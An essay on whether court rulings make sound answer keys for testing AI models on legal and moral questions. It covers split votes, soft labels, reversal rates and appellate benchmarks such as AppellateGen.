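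In *Hard Cases* (1975), Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman learning and patience. Hercules works out which set of principles best fits and justifies a legal system's statutes and past decisions as a whole, then decides the new case by those principles. Dworkin thought there is almost always a right answer of this kind, even when competent lawyers disagree and nobody can prove which of them has found it.

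If Dworkin is right, even hard cases have right answers, so an answer key is possible in principle. But a key copied from court rulings may contain errors, so a model that disagrees with a court may be correct. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, is imaginary, so a tester can find out who was right only by comparing the model's argument with the court's, and a label of 1 or 0 contains no argument.

### When a ruling is evidence, and when it creates the answer

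John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He was writing about social institutions in general, but the distinction also helps with labels.

- **Perfect procedural justice** needs a separate standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If equal shares of a cake are fair, letting one person cut and take the last piece will produce them.
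- **Imperfect procedural justice** has the separate standard but no such guarantee. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. It should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but even a careful trial can fail.
- **Pure procedural justice** has no separate standard. After a series of fair bets, whatever each gambler ends up with is fair.

The conviction in the Justus case is of the imperfect kind. Either the boy meant to help with the robbery or he did not, and the ruling is evidence of which is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the court is.

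When a judge sets a prison sentence, the ruling can create the right answer, at least within the range the law allows. If a statute allows two to six years for a theft and the judge chooses four, there may have been nothing that made four years right and three and a half wrong before that choice. A court's award for pain and suffering is similar, since there is no price list for either.

Rawls added that a pure procedure only works if people actually carry it out. For example, nobody owes money on a bet that never took place. So when a model also outputs "four years", it has predicted the judge's choice, because no correct sentence existed before the hearing. That choice may depend on which judge hears the case.

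### Two experiments with a different answer key

Researchers can avoid relying on a court by basing the answer key on legal doctrine, the rules and precedents that are supposed to govern a case. They can then grade judges as well as models. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School did this twice, using cases that other researchers had already given to judges.

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which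 judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never the defendant's character.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools. They found the opposite pattern in the students, who followed the precedent and ignored sympathy.

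In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and it behaved like the students. They then tried to make it act more like a judge, with little success. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and even told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

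Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann (2024) had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. American states have different laws on damages, so a court hearing a case about an accident in another state must first choose which state's law applies. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a looser standard that tends to favor the parties' shared home state. The same accident could therefore call for opposite answers in the two courts. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic, but this time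 sympathy had no detectable effect.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, followed the law in 100 percent of runs, and the judges did so in 52 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also made no errors. The judges were not guessing at random, although 52 percent is about what coin flips would produce with only two states to choose from. Klerman and Spamann found that judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77 percent of the time and South Dakota's standard less than half the time. Many seem to have preferred the traditional place-of-accident rule whichever court they were in.

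If the judges' majority answer had been the key, a model that applied South Dakota's standard correctly would have lost points for it.

### Were the judges wrong?

One reading is that the judges made mistakes. The accident case supports this fairly well, because preferring the traditional rule in a state that has abandoned it looks more like habit than a considered view of justice. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

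On the other reading, good judges depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran's argument that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength" because it lets them avoid morally or socially bad outcomes. Klerman and Spamann found that some judges avoided a cap on damages, possibly because they believed an injured person deserves full compensation. *Silicon Formalism* counts departures from the law as errors but concedes that they may be legitimate uses of discretion when the law is a loose standard.

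Posner and Saran support this reading by arguing that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like the students and few people think students make better judges than professionals. But experienced judges may be better overall and still be worse at ignoring how likable a defendant is, which weakens the argument. If sympathy was a good reason to rule for a defendant, it is also odd that none of the judges mentioned it in their written reasons. Still, Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so a judge who declined to follow it was not necessarily breaking the law. The accident case has a clearer answer key, at least in Wyoming.

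The models' strictness may also depend on their instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, while the people balanced the two. Asking the models to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. Models newer than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, may balance law and justice differently.

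Posner does not want AI to replace judges, even if it applies rules more accurately. He said in the lecture about close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### From a legal label to a moral one

The case for using rulings as moral labels starts from Nay's claim in *Law Informs Code* that law has public legitimacy. Nay also argues that legislators cannot foresee every situation, so they write broad standards such as "reasonable care" and leave courts to work out case by case what these require. The resulting decisions contain a great deal of practical thinking about how people should treat one another. Even Holmes, who advised looking at the law as a bad man would, called it the "external deposit of our moral life".

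Some alignment researchers want to use this method without the courts' answers. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting difficult questions that people might ask an AI system, varying their details, and having experts and members of the public judge them. A model could then reason from these cases much as a lawyer reasons from precedent. The proposal keeps the accumulated reasoning but not the authority of a court, so it supports learning from cases more than using existing rulings as the answer key.

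The main objection is that judges often have to apply law they think is wrong. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". In a student loan case, for example, she might add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, but a label would record only who won. A model that called her ruling unfair would be marked wrong even though she agreed with it. Some rulings that courts once treated as good law, such as those upholding segregation, are now widely condemned.

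Legal words can also mislead. Holmes gives the example of "malice", which in everyday speech means wanting to hurt someone. In the law of his day, a person could be liable for a "malicious" false statement without any ill will, if the statement was plainly likely to cause harm. A tester who turned such a ruling into the moral label "acted maliciously" would wrongly accuse that person of wanting to hurt someone.

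A correct legal answer about a broken contract may leave the moral question open. Suppose a builder has promised to renovate a kitchen, and someone else offers much more for the same week. The builder could take the better job, compensate the first customer in full and still earn more. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave advice on this kind of choice. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. A court would usually order the builder to pay damages rather than do the work. That fits Holmes's view that the legal duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will pay damages if you break it, but it does not tell the builder whether he ought to keep his word.

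*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) raises the different problem that common-law judges make law as well as apply it. They sometimes have to reinterpret precedent as society changes, using moral and political judgment. A model trained on old rulings will tend to follow the old law. If it applies existing precedent and the court departs from that precedent, the answer key marks its answer wrong, even though it may have correctly described the law as it stood before the ruling.

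The argument is also a reason not to treat the new ruling as morally correct. Valvoda and colleagues believe that judges have a duty to reach morally correct decisions, but they point out that litigants, politicians, scholars and the public disagree about which decisions those are. There is no agreed way to weigh these groups' views, so it is extremely hard to tell whether a model has decided well. The court's authority to choose among those views is a good reason for the parties to obey its ruling, but a person who thinks the court chose badly can accept that authority and still reject the ruling as a moral label.

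Rulings are probably better moral evidence where the law leaves the judge room for moral judgment. A family court deciding what is best for a child faces a question much like one an ethicist would ask. Norton's ruling on a student loan is much weaker evidence of what she thinks is fair, because she had to follow a higher court.

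## What should the label be when the judges disagree?

Norton decides her student loan cases alone, but higher courts usually decide by panel vote. Suppose seven judges at the European Court of Human Rights hear a complaint about an unfair trial. Four find a violation and three do not. The label is "violation", as it would be if all seven had agreed. A model that answers "no violation" gets no credit, although three judges who studied the whole file gave the same answer. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, the label would be "no violation" and the model would get credit.

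*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) reproduces part of a real judgment in which the Court held "by nine votes to eight" that a state had not violated the right to a fair trial.

### Soft labels and how to score them

A soft label records the share of judges who voted each way. For the 4–3 case, it is 57 percent "violation" and 43 percent "no violation", whereas the usual "hard" label is 100 percent "violation".

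Developers can use soft labels in training. They usually train this kind of model by reducing its cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the labeled answer. If q is the label's share for an answer and p is the model's probability for it, then

cross-entropy = −Σ q × ln(p)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Testers can also score a finished model against the votes. Xu and colleagues do this with DistCE, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the judges' votes:

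DistCE = ½ × Σ |p − q|

It is 0 when the two match and 1 when the model is certain of an answer that no judge gave.

Take a 5–2 vote and a model that gives the majority's answer a probability of 95 percent:

- DistCE = ½ × (|0.95 − 5/7| + |0.05 − 2/7|) ≈ 0.24
- Loss with the hard label = −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.05
- Loss with the soft label = −(5/7 × ln(0.95) + 2/7 × ln(0.05)) ≈ 0.89

The soft loss is high mainly because the model gave only 5 percent to an answer that two of the seven judges chose. If the model had matched the vote and given the majority's answer 71 percent, its soft loss would have been 0.60, the lowest possible for this case, but its hard loss would have risen to 0.34. Hard labels therefore push a model toward certainty even when the judges disagree.

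### The Strasbourg study

Xu and colleagues wrote a program to collect the vote counts from about 11,000 Strasbourg judgments. One case can involve several articles of the Convention, so they counted each alleged violation of an article separately. This gave 17,604 case-article pairs, and the judges split on only about 7 percent of them. The researchers trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to legal text, on cases up to 2016 and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. The model's input was the facts of the case and the list of articles the applicant relied on.

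The model's F1 was 69 out of 100 on unanimous votes and 54 on split votes. The split-vote score is based on only 112 pairs and varied by several points between training runs, but the gap is large enough that split votes probably were harder for the model.

The researchers also measured how much the facts helped by comparing the probability the model gave to the recorded answer with the probability from a twin model that was not given the facts. The facts helped on unanimous votes. On split votes their average effect was slightly negative, so the model would have done about as well without them.

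Among the cases with split votes, a close vote such as 4–3 was apparently no harder for the model than a lopsided one such as 6–1. The correlation between how evenly the judges divided and how hard the case was for the model was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

Part of the gap between unanimous and split votes may come from how the Court sorts its cases. Committees of three judges handle complaints that the Court's established case law already answers, and they can give judgment only if all three agree. Any committee judgments in the test set would therefore be unanimous and routine. The model may have done better on the unanimous group because its training data included many similar cases.

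Xu and colleagues then tried two ways of bringing the model's probabilities closer to the votes: training it on soft labels, and temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models.

| Version of LegalBERT | DistCE, unanimous votes | DistCE, split votes | DistCE, all votes | F1, split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 54 |
| Soft labels | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 46 |
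| Hard labels with temperature scaling | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 54 |

Soft labels barely changed DistCE, and F1 on split votes fell. One likely reason is that only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs had a split vote, and the soft and hard labels are identical for all the others.

### Why temperature scaling only appeared to help

Temperature scaling seems to do much better on split votes, where it cut DistCE from 0.41 to 0.28. The method divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 moves every probability toward 50 percent without changing which answer ranks highest, so F1 stayed the same.

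Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 5.5, which lowers a confidence of 95 percent to about 63 percent. On a 5–2 vote, that reduces DistCE from 0.24 to 0.08. But the method applies the same correction to every case. The great majority of votes are unanimous, and on those it raises DistCE from 0.05 to 0.37.

Even the DistCE of 0.28 on split votes is unimpressive. A program that ignored the text and always answered 50 percent would get 0.36 on a 6–1 vote, 0.21 on a 5–2 vote and 0.07 on a 4–3 vote. About 60 percent of the split votes in seven-judge panels had a single dissenter, so this program would average between 0.24 and 0.30. Scaling had made the model's predictions less confident in all cases, without distinguishing the ones that would divide the judges.

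Temperature scaling did reduce the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from about 24 percentage points to 3. A model can therefore be well calibrated in the usual sense and still be unable to predict when judges will disagree.

### Newer models on divided cases

LegalBERT is a small model from 2020, and current language models score far higher on divided cases. In October 2026, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* reported tests of ten models from this year on 110 U.S. Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models read the facts and answered a yes-or-no question about the law. On average, they gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have matched the Court 57 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 matched the Court in 97 percent of cases and Qwen3.7-Flash, the lowest, in 77 percent.

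The researchers attribute this mostly to recall, since the Court decided all of these cases by June 2025 and the models had probably read about them. This fits with Stiglitz's 82 percent, which came from testing a model that had no rulings to recall on a term with many unanimous cases. It would be surprising if models with no special training used legal reasoning to reach 91 percent on only divided cases.

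The study's main test gives each case two labels, one for a justice in the majority and one for a justice in dissent. The model gets a profile of an unnamed justice's legal philosophy, drawn from earlier opinions, and has to say how that justice would answer. The profile might show that the justice cares more about a statute's text than its purpose. The models were right about 83 percent of the justices who wrote for the Court but only 41 percent of those who wrote the dissent. Even with the dissenter's profile, they usually gave the majority's answer. Muse Spark 1.3 did best on dissents, at 57 percent.

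There is some evidence that these models express more uncertainty when lawyers disagree. Three law-trained annotators classified the philosophy behind each opinion, and all ten models chose "hard to say" more often on the questions where the annotators disagreed. That doesn't show that models can predict when judges will disagree, and models forecasting Supreme Court rulings tend to predict too many split votes.

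### What a vote share measures

A soft label treats a 5–2 vote as if 71 percent of judges held one view and 29 percent the other. That reading would be justified for a survey that asked enough judges separately, but a panel is small and its members talk to each other.

Panel size affects the label even if each judge votes independently. Suppose 70 percent of the judges on a large court would find a violation in some case. If the court picks a panel of three at random, all three will agree 37 percent of the time, and the majority will find no violation 22 percent of the time. With seven judges, these figures fall to 8 percent and 13 percent. A unanimous panel of three is much weaker evidence of wide agreement than a unanimous panel of seven. A judge sitting alone, like the one who convicted the real Justus, always produces a label of 100 percent.

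**Justices' votes are also correlated.** According to *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on resolving disputes with language models, Guimera and Sales-Pardo predicted 83 percent of U.S. Supreme Court justices' votes using only the other eight votes in the case and the justices' past votes. In the term that ended this summer, 16 decisions were 6–3. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* shows that the same six justices outvoted the same three in 13 of them, so those votes look more like two opinions than nine.

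**Some judges disagree without saying so.** Many courts value unanimity, and a dissent takes time to write and usually doesn't help the losing party, so a judge with mild doubts may join the majority. In the U.S. federal courts of appeals, only a few percent of decisions have a dissent. Other courts publish no dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its deliberations secret, and French courts do much the same. Every ruling from these courts looks unanimous, so nobody can build soft labels from them.

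**Judges can also have reasons for their votes besides the merits of the case.** The chief justice of the U.S. Supreme Court chooses who writes the Court's opinion only when he is in the majority, which gives him a reason to join a majority he only partly agrees with. Chief Justice Roberts was in the majority in 96 percent of last term's decisions, but that alone does not show strategy, because a justice with views near the middle of the Court would also be in the majority most of the time. In Strasbourg, Xu and colleagues cite research showing that judges from the accused country are more likely than other judges to dissent when the Court finds a violation. A lone dissent may therefore reflect the judge's nationality more than the difficulty of the case.

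Xu and colleagues also looked for case features associated with closer votes. When the judges split, they divided slightly more evenly if the accused state was an established democracy. The paper reports a larger effect for vulnerable applicants, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives a p-value of 0.006, but the test statistic of 1.89 corresponds to about 0.06, so this difference could easily be chance.

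### How often courts agree

Judges were unanimous on about 93 percent of the alleged violations in the Strasbourg data. The U.S. Supreme Court is unanimous far less often. Supreme Court Report counts 23 unanimous decisions among the 57 argued cases of October Term 2025, or 40 percent. Two more were decided without dissent by fewer than nine justices, which brings the share without a dissent to 44 percent. The unanimity rate was 42 percent the term before, down from half two years earlier, according to The Washington Times (2025).

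These rates depend on the cases a court hears as well as the judges who hear them. Vladeck points out in *158. The Court's Unanimity is Greatly Exaggerated* that many of the cases the justices choose to hear are technical disputes with no obvious political side.

The rates also leave out emergency applications, which ask the Court to act quickly, often by suspending a lower court's order. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counts 133 full-Court rulings on such applications during October Term 2025, more than twice the number of argued cases, and finds that the justices' divisions were consistently ideological. Morales (2026), in *A Troubling Milestone*, reports that the Court now decides more cases through these kinds of orders than through its standard procedure, and that the orders are largely unsigned, with little explanation of how the justices voted. A test builder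 would have to guess the vote for many of these rulings.

### Same outcome, different reasons

Even a complete vote count can hide a disagreement, because judges may support the same outcome for different reasons. Vladeck's example is *Seven County*, a 2025 case about how thoroughly federal agencies must study a project's environmental effects. The Court voted 8–0 to reverse. Five justices joined an opinion that cut back the environmental law considerably, while the other three agreed with the outcome but would have ruled on much narrower grounds. Vladeck thinks the ruling was really 5–3. In 7 of the Court's 23 unanimous decisions last term, the justices agreed only on the outcome.

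Sometimes a majority of judges agree on the outcome but not on the reasons. The opinion with the most support among them is then called a plurality opinion. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court told lower courts to follow the justices who had supported the outcome on the "narrowest grounds". This rule works poorly when no set of reasons is narrower than the others.

A court's decision can conflict with the majority's view of every argument, as it did in *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949). A company from Washington, D.C., wanted to sue a Virginia company in federal court under a law that Congress had passed for such cases. Three justices upheld the law because of Congress's special power over the capital. Two rejected that argument but upheld the law because they thought the capital counted as a state. The remaining four rejected both arguments. The company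 won 5–4, although six justices rejected the first argument and seven the second. A model that agreed with most of the justices on each argument would conclude that the company should lose, and its answer would be wrong according to the label.

### Is a model that sides with the dissent partly right?

If a tester gives credit in proportion to the vote, a model that sides with the three dissenters on a nine-judge court earns a third of a point. There is a good case for partial credit, because a zero would score the model the same as one whose answer no judge would accept. The dissenters are experienced judges who read the same briefs, so their answer is at least one that a competent lawyer could reach. If Hart was right about unclear rules, there may have been no single correct answer until the Court ruled. Later courts also adopt some dissents as law.

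The usual reply is that law needs one answer. A prisoner either goes free or stays in prison, and lower courts have to know which rule to apply. Adam Feldman, who compiles statistics on the Supreme Court, told The Washington Times (2026) that concurrences and dissents "don't set law". A lawyer who told a client the day after the ruling that the dissent was the law would be completely wrong. Dworkin could add that a hard question can still have one right answer, so a 6–3 vote does not make an answer two-thirds correct.

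The reply is convincing when a test is about what the law is now. It is much weaker when the model has to decide the case for itself from the materials the judges had. The ruling did not exist at that point, so a model that reaches the dissent's answer has not misreported anything.

Still, the vote is a poor way to set credit. When the same six justices keep outvoting the same three, a third of a point for agreeing with the three mostly reflects which presidents got to appoint justices. With three different appointments, the same answer could have earned two-thirds of a point, though the legal arguments for it would be no better.

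A simpler solution is to keep the hard label and report unanimous and split cases separately, as Xu and colleagues did. A wrong answer in a unanimous case is usually stronger evidence against the model, at least where judges feel free to dissent. In a split case, a tester can compare the model's reasons with both opinions and check whether it found the point that divided the court. Rulings by a single judge, including the one in the Justus case, belong in a separate group because no other judge voted.

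## When a higher court reverses, which ruling is the right label?

Courts can disagree with each other, just as judges on one panel can. If the North Carolina Court of Appeals had set aside the conviction in the real Justus case, a test builder would have had to choose which of two opposite rulings about the same boy to use as the label.

### One dispute through three courts

A Scottish case shows how much can depend on that choice. In August 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer in a café in Paisley. Donoghue said that the remains of a snail came out of the bottle and that she fell ill. She had no contract with the café, because her friend had paid, so she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson. He replied that even if her story was true, he owed no duty of care to a customer he had no contract with.

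The first judge ruled in 1930 that Donoghue had a case. Stevenson appealed, and later that year the appeals judges ruled for him by three to one. Donoghue appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which ruled for her in 1932 by three to two.

| Ruling | Did Donoghue win? | Did the appeal succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, 1930 | Yes | No appeal yet |
| Appeals judges, 1930 | No | Yes |
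| House of Lords, 1932 | Yes | Yes |

A model that sides with Donoghue is scored as wrong if the label comes from the middle court and right if it comes from either of the other two. If the label instead records whether the appeal succeeded, it is "yes" for both appeals, even though Donoghue lost the first and won the second.

### What "appeal allowed" means in the datasets

Several datasets nevertheless label appeals this way. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) presents 702,945 Indian cases. The label is 0 if the court rejected all of the appellant's appeals, 1 if it accepted all and 2 if it accepted some. The dataset mixes the Supreme Court, high courts, tribunals and district courts, so a 1 can mean that a high court overturned a trial court or that the Supreme Court overturned a high court.

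Success rates also differ by court. In the test cases from January 2020 to April 2024, the Supreme Court accepted 68 percent and the tribunals 47 percent. A model that can identify the court from the text can therefore use that to help predict the label without analyzing the dispute.

The label for partial success looks unreliable. It applies to about 17 percent of the Supreme Court training cases but only 1.4 percent of the larger training set that also includes high court cases, so nearly all the partial successes, roughly 4,600 out of 4,700, come from the Supreme Court. High courts surely grant part of an appeal more often than that, so the difference probably comes from how the builders extracted the labels.

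*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reduces the outcome of an Indian appeal to a yes or no. Its system answers "granted" if the court gave the appellant all or part of what he wanted. A man who asked the court to quash his conviction and got six months off his sentence would count as "granted". With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the system reached an F1 of 81.5 out of 100 on 3,044 cases. But it extracts the deciding court's own conclusions on each issue and compares them with the appellant's request, so the score measures how well it reads a judgment more than how well it decides an appeal.

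*AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) labels 471 American negligence cases "affirm", "reverse" or "mixed". Readers can't tell from "affirm" whether the injured person won unless they know who won in the lower court, so the model's input includes the procedural history. The labels have a different meaning in 26 cases from the Illinois Claims Court, which hears claims against the state. In those cases, "affirm" means that the court accepted the claim and "reverse" means that it rejected it.

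Given the facts and the procedural history, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had F1 scores of 0.42 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for random guessing. Adding the relevant precedents did not help. Adding the passage in which the judges applied the law to the facts raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.70. This fits the suspicion that *Vichara*'s high score comes from reading the court's conclusions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

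### Why an affirmed ruling may still be wrong

American appeals judges check a ruling more or less closely depending on the kind of question involved. Lawyers call these levels of scrutiny standards of review.

- **Fresh review**, also known as *de novo* review, applies to questions of law, such as whether a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the public. The appeals judges give the trial judge's answer no special weight.
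- **Clear error** applies to a trial judge's findings of fact, such as whether a driver ran a red light. The appeals judges must be firmly convinced that the finding was a mistake. One federal appeals court wrote in 1988 that a ruling has to be wrong with the force of a "five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish".
- **Abuse of discretion** applies to choices that the law leaves to the trial judge, such as whether to admit an expert witness whose name arrived after the deadline. The choice stands if it was within reason.

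Suppose two trial judges receive the same late request for an expert witness, and one allows it while the other refuses. An appeals court could properly affirm both decisions, so affirming a decision doesn't mean it was the only right answer. Appeals judges can also affirm a decision when they agree that the trial judge made a mistake, if they think the mistake did not affect the result. They also usually ignore arguments that the lawyers failed to make at trial.

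If a model is tested on whether to affirm a ruling, the prompt should state the standard of review, because that standard determines whether disagreeing with the lower court about the facts is a reason to reverse. "Affirmed" is a much better label when the appeals court reviews a question of law afresh, because the judges have then given their own answer.

In many civil-law countries, appeals courts defer less to lower courts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AppellateGen* that Chinese appeals courts, known as courts of second instance, can re-examine both the facts and the law and accept new evidence. When a court with these powers affirms a ruling, its judges are more likely to have agreed with it.

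### How often higher courts reverse

Published reversal rates differ enormously:

| Courts | Period | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. courts of appeals | Year to September 2025 | 7.9% |
| U.S. Supreme Court | October Term 2024 | 74.6% |
| Chinese courts of second instance | 2021–2023 | 10–11% |

The first figure comes from U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* and the second from Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, which reports 47 reversals in 63 cases. Yang and colleagues take the Chinese rate from official court statistics and report more than 637,000 changed verdicts.

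The Supreme Court's high reversal rate partly reflects how it selects cases, so it doesn't show that American appeals judges are wrong three quarters of the time and trial judges almost never. The courts of appeals have to hear most of the appeals that reach them, including many weak ones. The Supreme Court receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) reports that it decided only 68 argued cases in each of the 2023 and 2024 terms. The justices tend to choose rulings they doubt. The Texas Supreme Court also chooses most of its cases, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics* (2026) puts its reversal rate at 75.8 percent for the latest term. The two courts have different judges and apply different law, so their similar reversal rates suggest that selection explains much of the figure.

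Selection makes reversal rates for individual courts especially misleading. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) shows that the justices reversed the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in 100 percent of the cases they decided from it, but there were only four. The Ninth Circuit decides about 5,000 appeals on the merits a year. These counts don't include an overall rate for October Term 2025, but The Texas Lawbook reports that the justices reversed or vacated 8 of the 12 cases they took from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas.

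The reversal rate also depends on how rulings are counted. U.S. Courts counts a ruling as affirmed if the higher court affirmed one part and reversed another, and it includes dismissed appeals in the total. Of the appeals that courts either affirmed or reversed, they reversed about 10.5 percent. That is close to the Chinese rate, but Chinese judges can reverse because of evidence the first court never saw.

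One unusual group of cases can also distort a national figure. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed 153 of its 176 criminal cases that year, or 87 percent. The table doesn't include reasons, but a likely one is President Trump's mass pardon of January 6 defendants in January 2025, which ended many pending appeals without a finding that the trial judge had erred. Excluding that court lowers the national reversal rate in criminal cases from 7.5 to 5.4 percent.

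### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose trial courts issue 1,000 rulings. The losing side appeals 100 of them, and higher courts reverse 10. The reversal rate is 10 percent of appealed rulings and 1 percent of all rulings, but neither number is the share of all rulings that were wrong.

Many wrong rulings never reach a higher court, because an appeal costs money and the stakes may be small. Others do reach one and survive because of the deferential standards of review. If we assume for the moment that higher courts never reverse a correct ruling, then

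reversals = rulings × error rate × share of wrong rulings appealed × share of those reversed

If losers appeal every wrong ruling and the higher courts catch them all, 10 reversals mean 10 wrong rulings, an error rate of 1 percent. If losers appeal only one wrong ruling in ten and the higher courts catch half of those, the same 10 reversals mean 200 wrong rulings, an error rate of 20 percent:

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 10

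The true rate could even be below 1 percent, since a higher court can reverse a ruling that was correct. A test builder cannot tell from the reversal rate alone which of these rates is closest to the truth, and so cannot use it as an estimate of label noise.

Selection also limits what a model's score means. The 100 appeals are disputes that somebody thought worth another year or more of litigation. A model's accuracy on them could be quite different from its accuracy on the other 900 cases, many of which may have had an obvious answer.

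### AppellateGen

Most tests treat each judgment as a separate case, but AppellateGen, released in January 2026, links 7,351 Chinese trial judgments to the judgments on appeal. A model receives the trial judgment and any new facts, and has to write the appeal judgment, including whether to affirm or reverse. "Reverse" covers both a changed result and an order for a new trial.

For each reversal, the dataset records whether the first court got the facts wrong, misapplied the law or broke a rule of procedure. It also records new facts that emerged on appeal, which matter a great deal for labels. For example, a court might order a woman to repay a loan, and the second court might reverse because she produces a bank receipt showing she had already paid. The first court may still have decided correctly on the evidence it had. A model that sees only that evidence and orders repayment has not made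 a mistake either.

In the full dataset, the second court affirmed 89.3 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues tested models on 500 affirmed and 500 reversed cases, so that always answering "affirm" would score 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, scored 66.5 percent. The largest Qwen3 model in the study, also from 2025, scored 61.4 percent on its own and 67.2 percent, the best result, when the researchers split the work into four steps: identify the disputed issues, look up the statutes, predict the result and write the judgment.

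The half-point lead over Gemini means little, because a smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy ranged from 58.4 to 66.5 percent when the researchers ran it through the four steps three times. Two models specialized in Chinese law scored only 35 and 37 percent. Scores that far below a coin flip suggest a problem beyond a lack of legal skill, perhaps that many of their answers were unusable.

Accuracy on a balanced test also overstates how useful a model would be with ordinary appeals. Suppose a model correctly predicts 67 percent of reversals and 67 percent of affirmances. Out of 1,000 ordinary appeals, it would correctly predict about 72 of the 107 reversals, but it would also predict reversal in about 295 cases that the court affirmed. About one in five of its predicted reversals would be right.

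The test probably also has hindsight leakage, because its builders took the new facts from the second judgment. The mere mention of a new fact there may hint that the judges reversed.

### Are higher courts more accurate, or only later?

Higher courts have advantages on questions of law. They usually have several judges, more time for each case and lawyers who have spent months explaining the first judge's errors. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. The actual gain is smaller because judges' votes are correlated. On questions of fact, the trial judge may well be more accurate, because appeals judges read a transcript and never see the witnesses.

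U.S. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *Brown v. Allen* (1953) that "reversal by a higher court is not proof that justice is thereby better done". He thought a super-Supreme Court would reverse a substantial share of his own court's reversals of state courts, and concluded that "we are infallible only because we are final". The scorer in H. L. A. Hart's discussion of games is in a similar position, because the scorer's rulings are final even when they are wrong.

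Ten judges ruled on Donoghue's claim across all the courts that heard it, and they split five to five. She won because three of the five who sided with her sat in the House of Lords. The Scottish appeals judges had followed their own 1929 ruling about mice in ginger beer bottles, so they arguably applied the existing law, which the House of Lords then changed. It is hard to call the later ruling more accurate because it helped create the standard for judging accuracy.

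Lower courts can also be reversed less often by learning what the court above them wants. Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reports that the justices found fault with appeals courts less often in October Term 2025 than in several earlier terms. Attorneys told Law360 that appeals judges are probably "becoming better attuned" to the Court's conservative majority. If so, those judges have become better at predicting the justices, but not necessarily better at law.

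### Choosing a label

**The last ruling** is the natural label for a test of what the law finally required of the parties. But a database may not include it yet, so a test builder who downloads a trial judgment in March will miss a reversal in June. And if the loser could not afford to appeal, the last ruling is the trial court's, which no other judge has checked.

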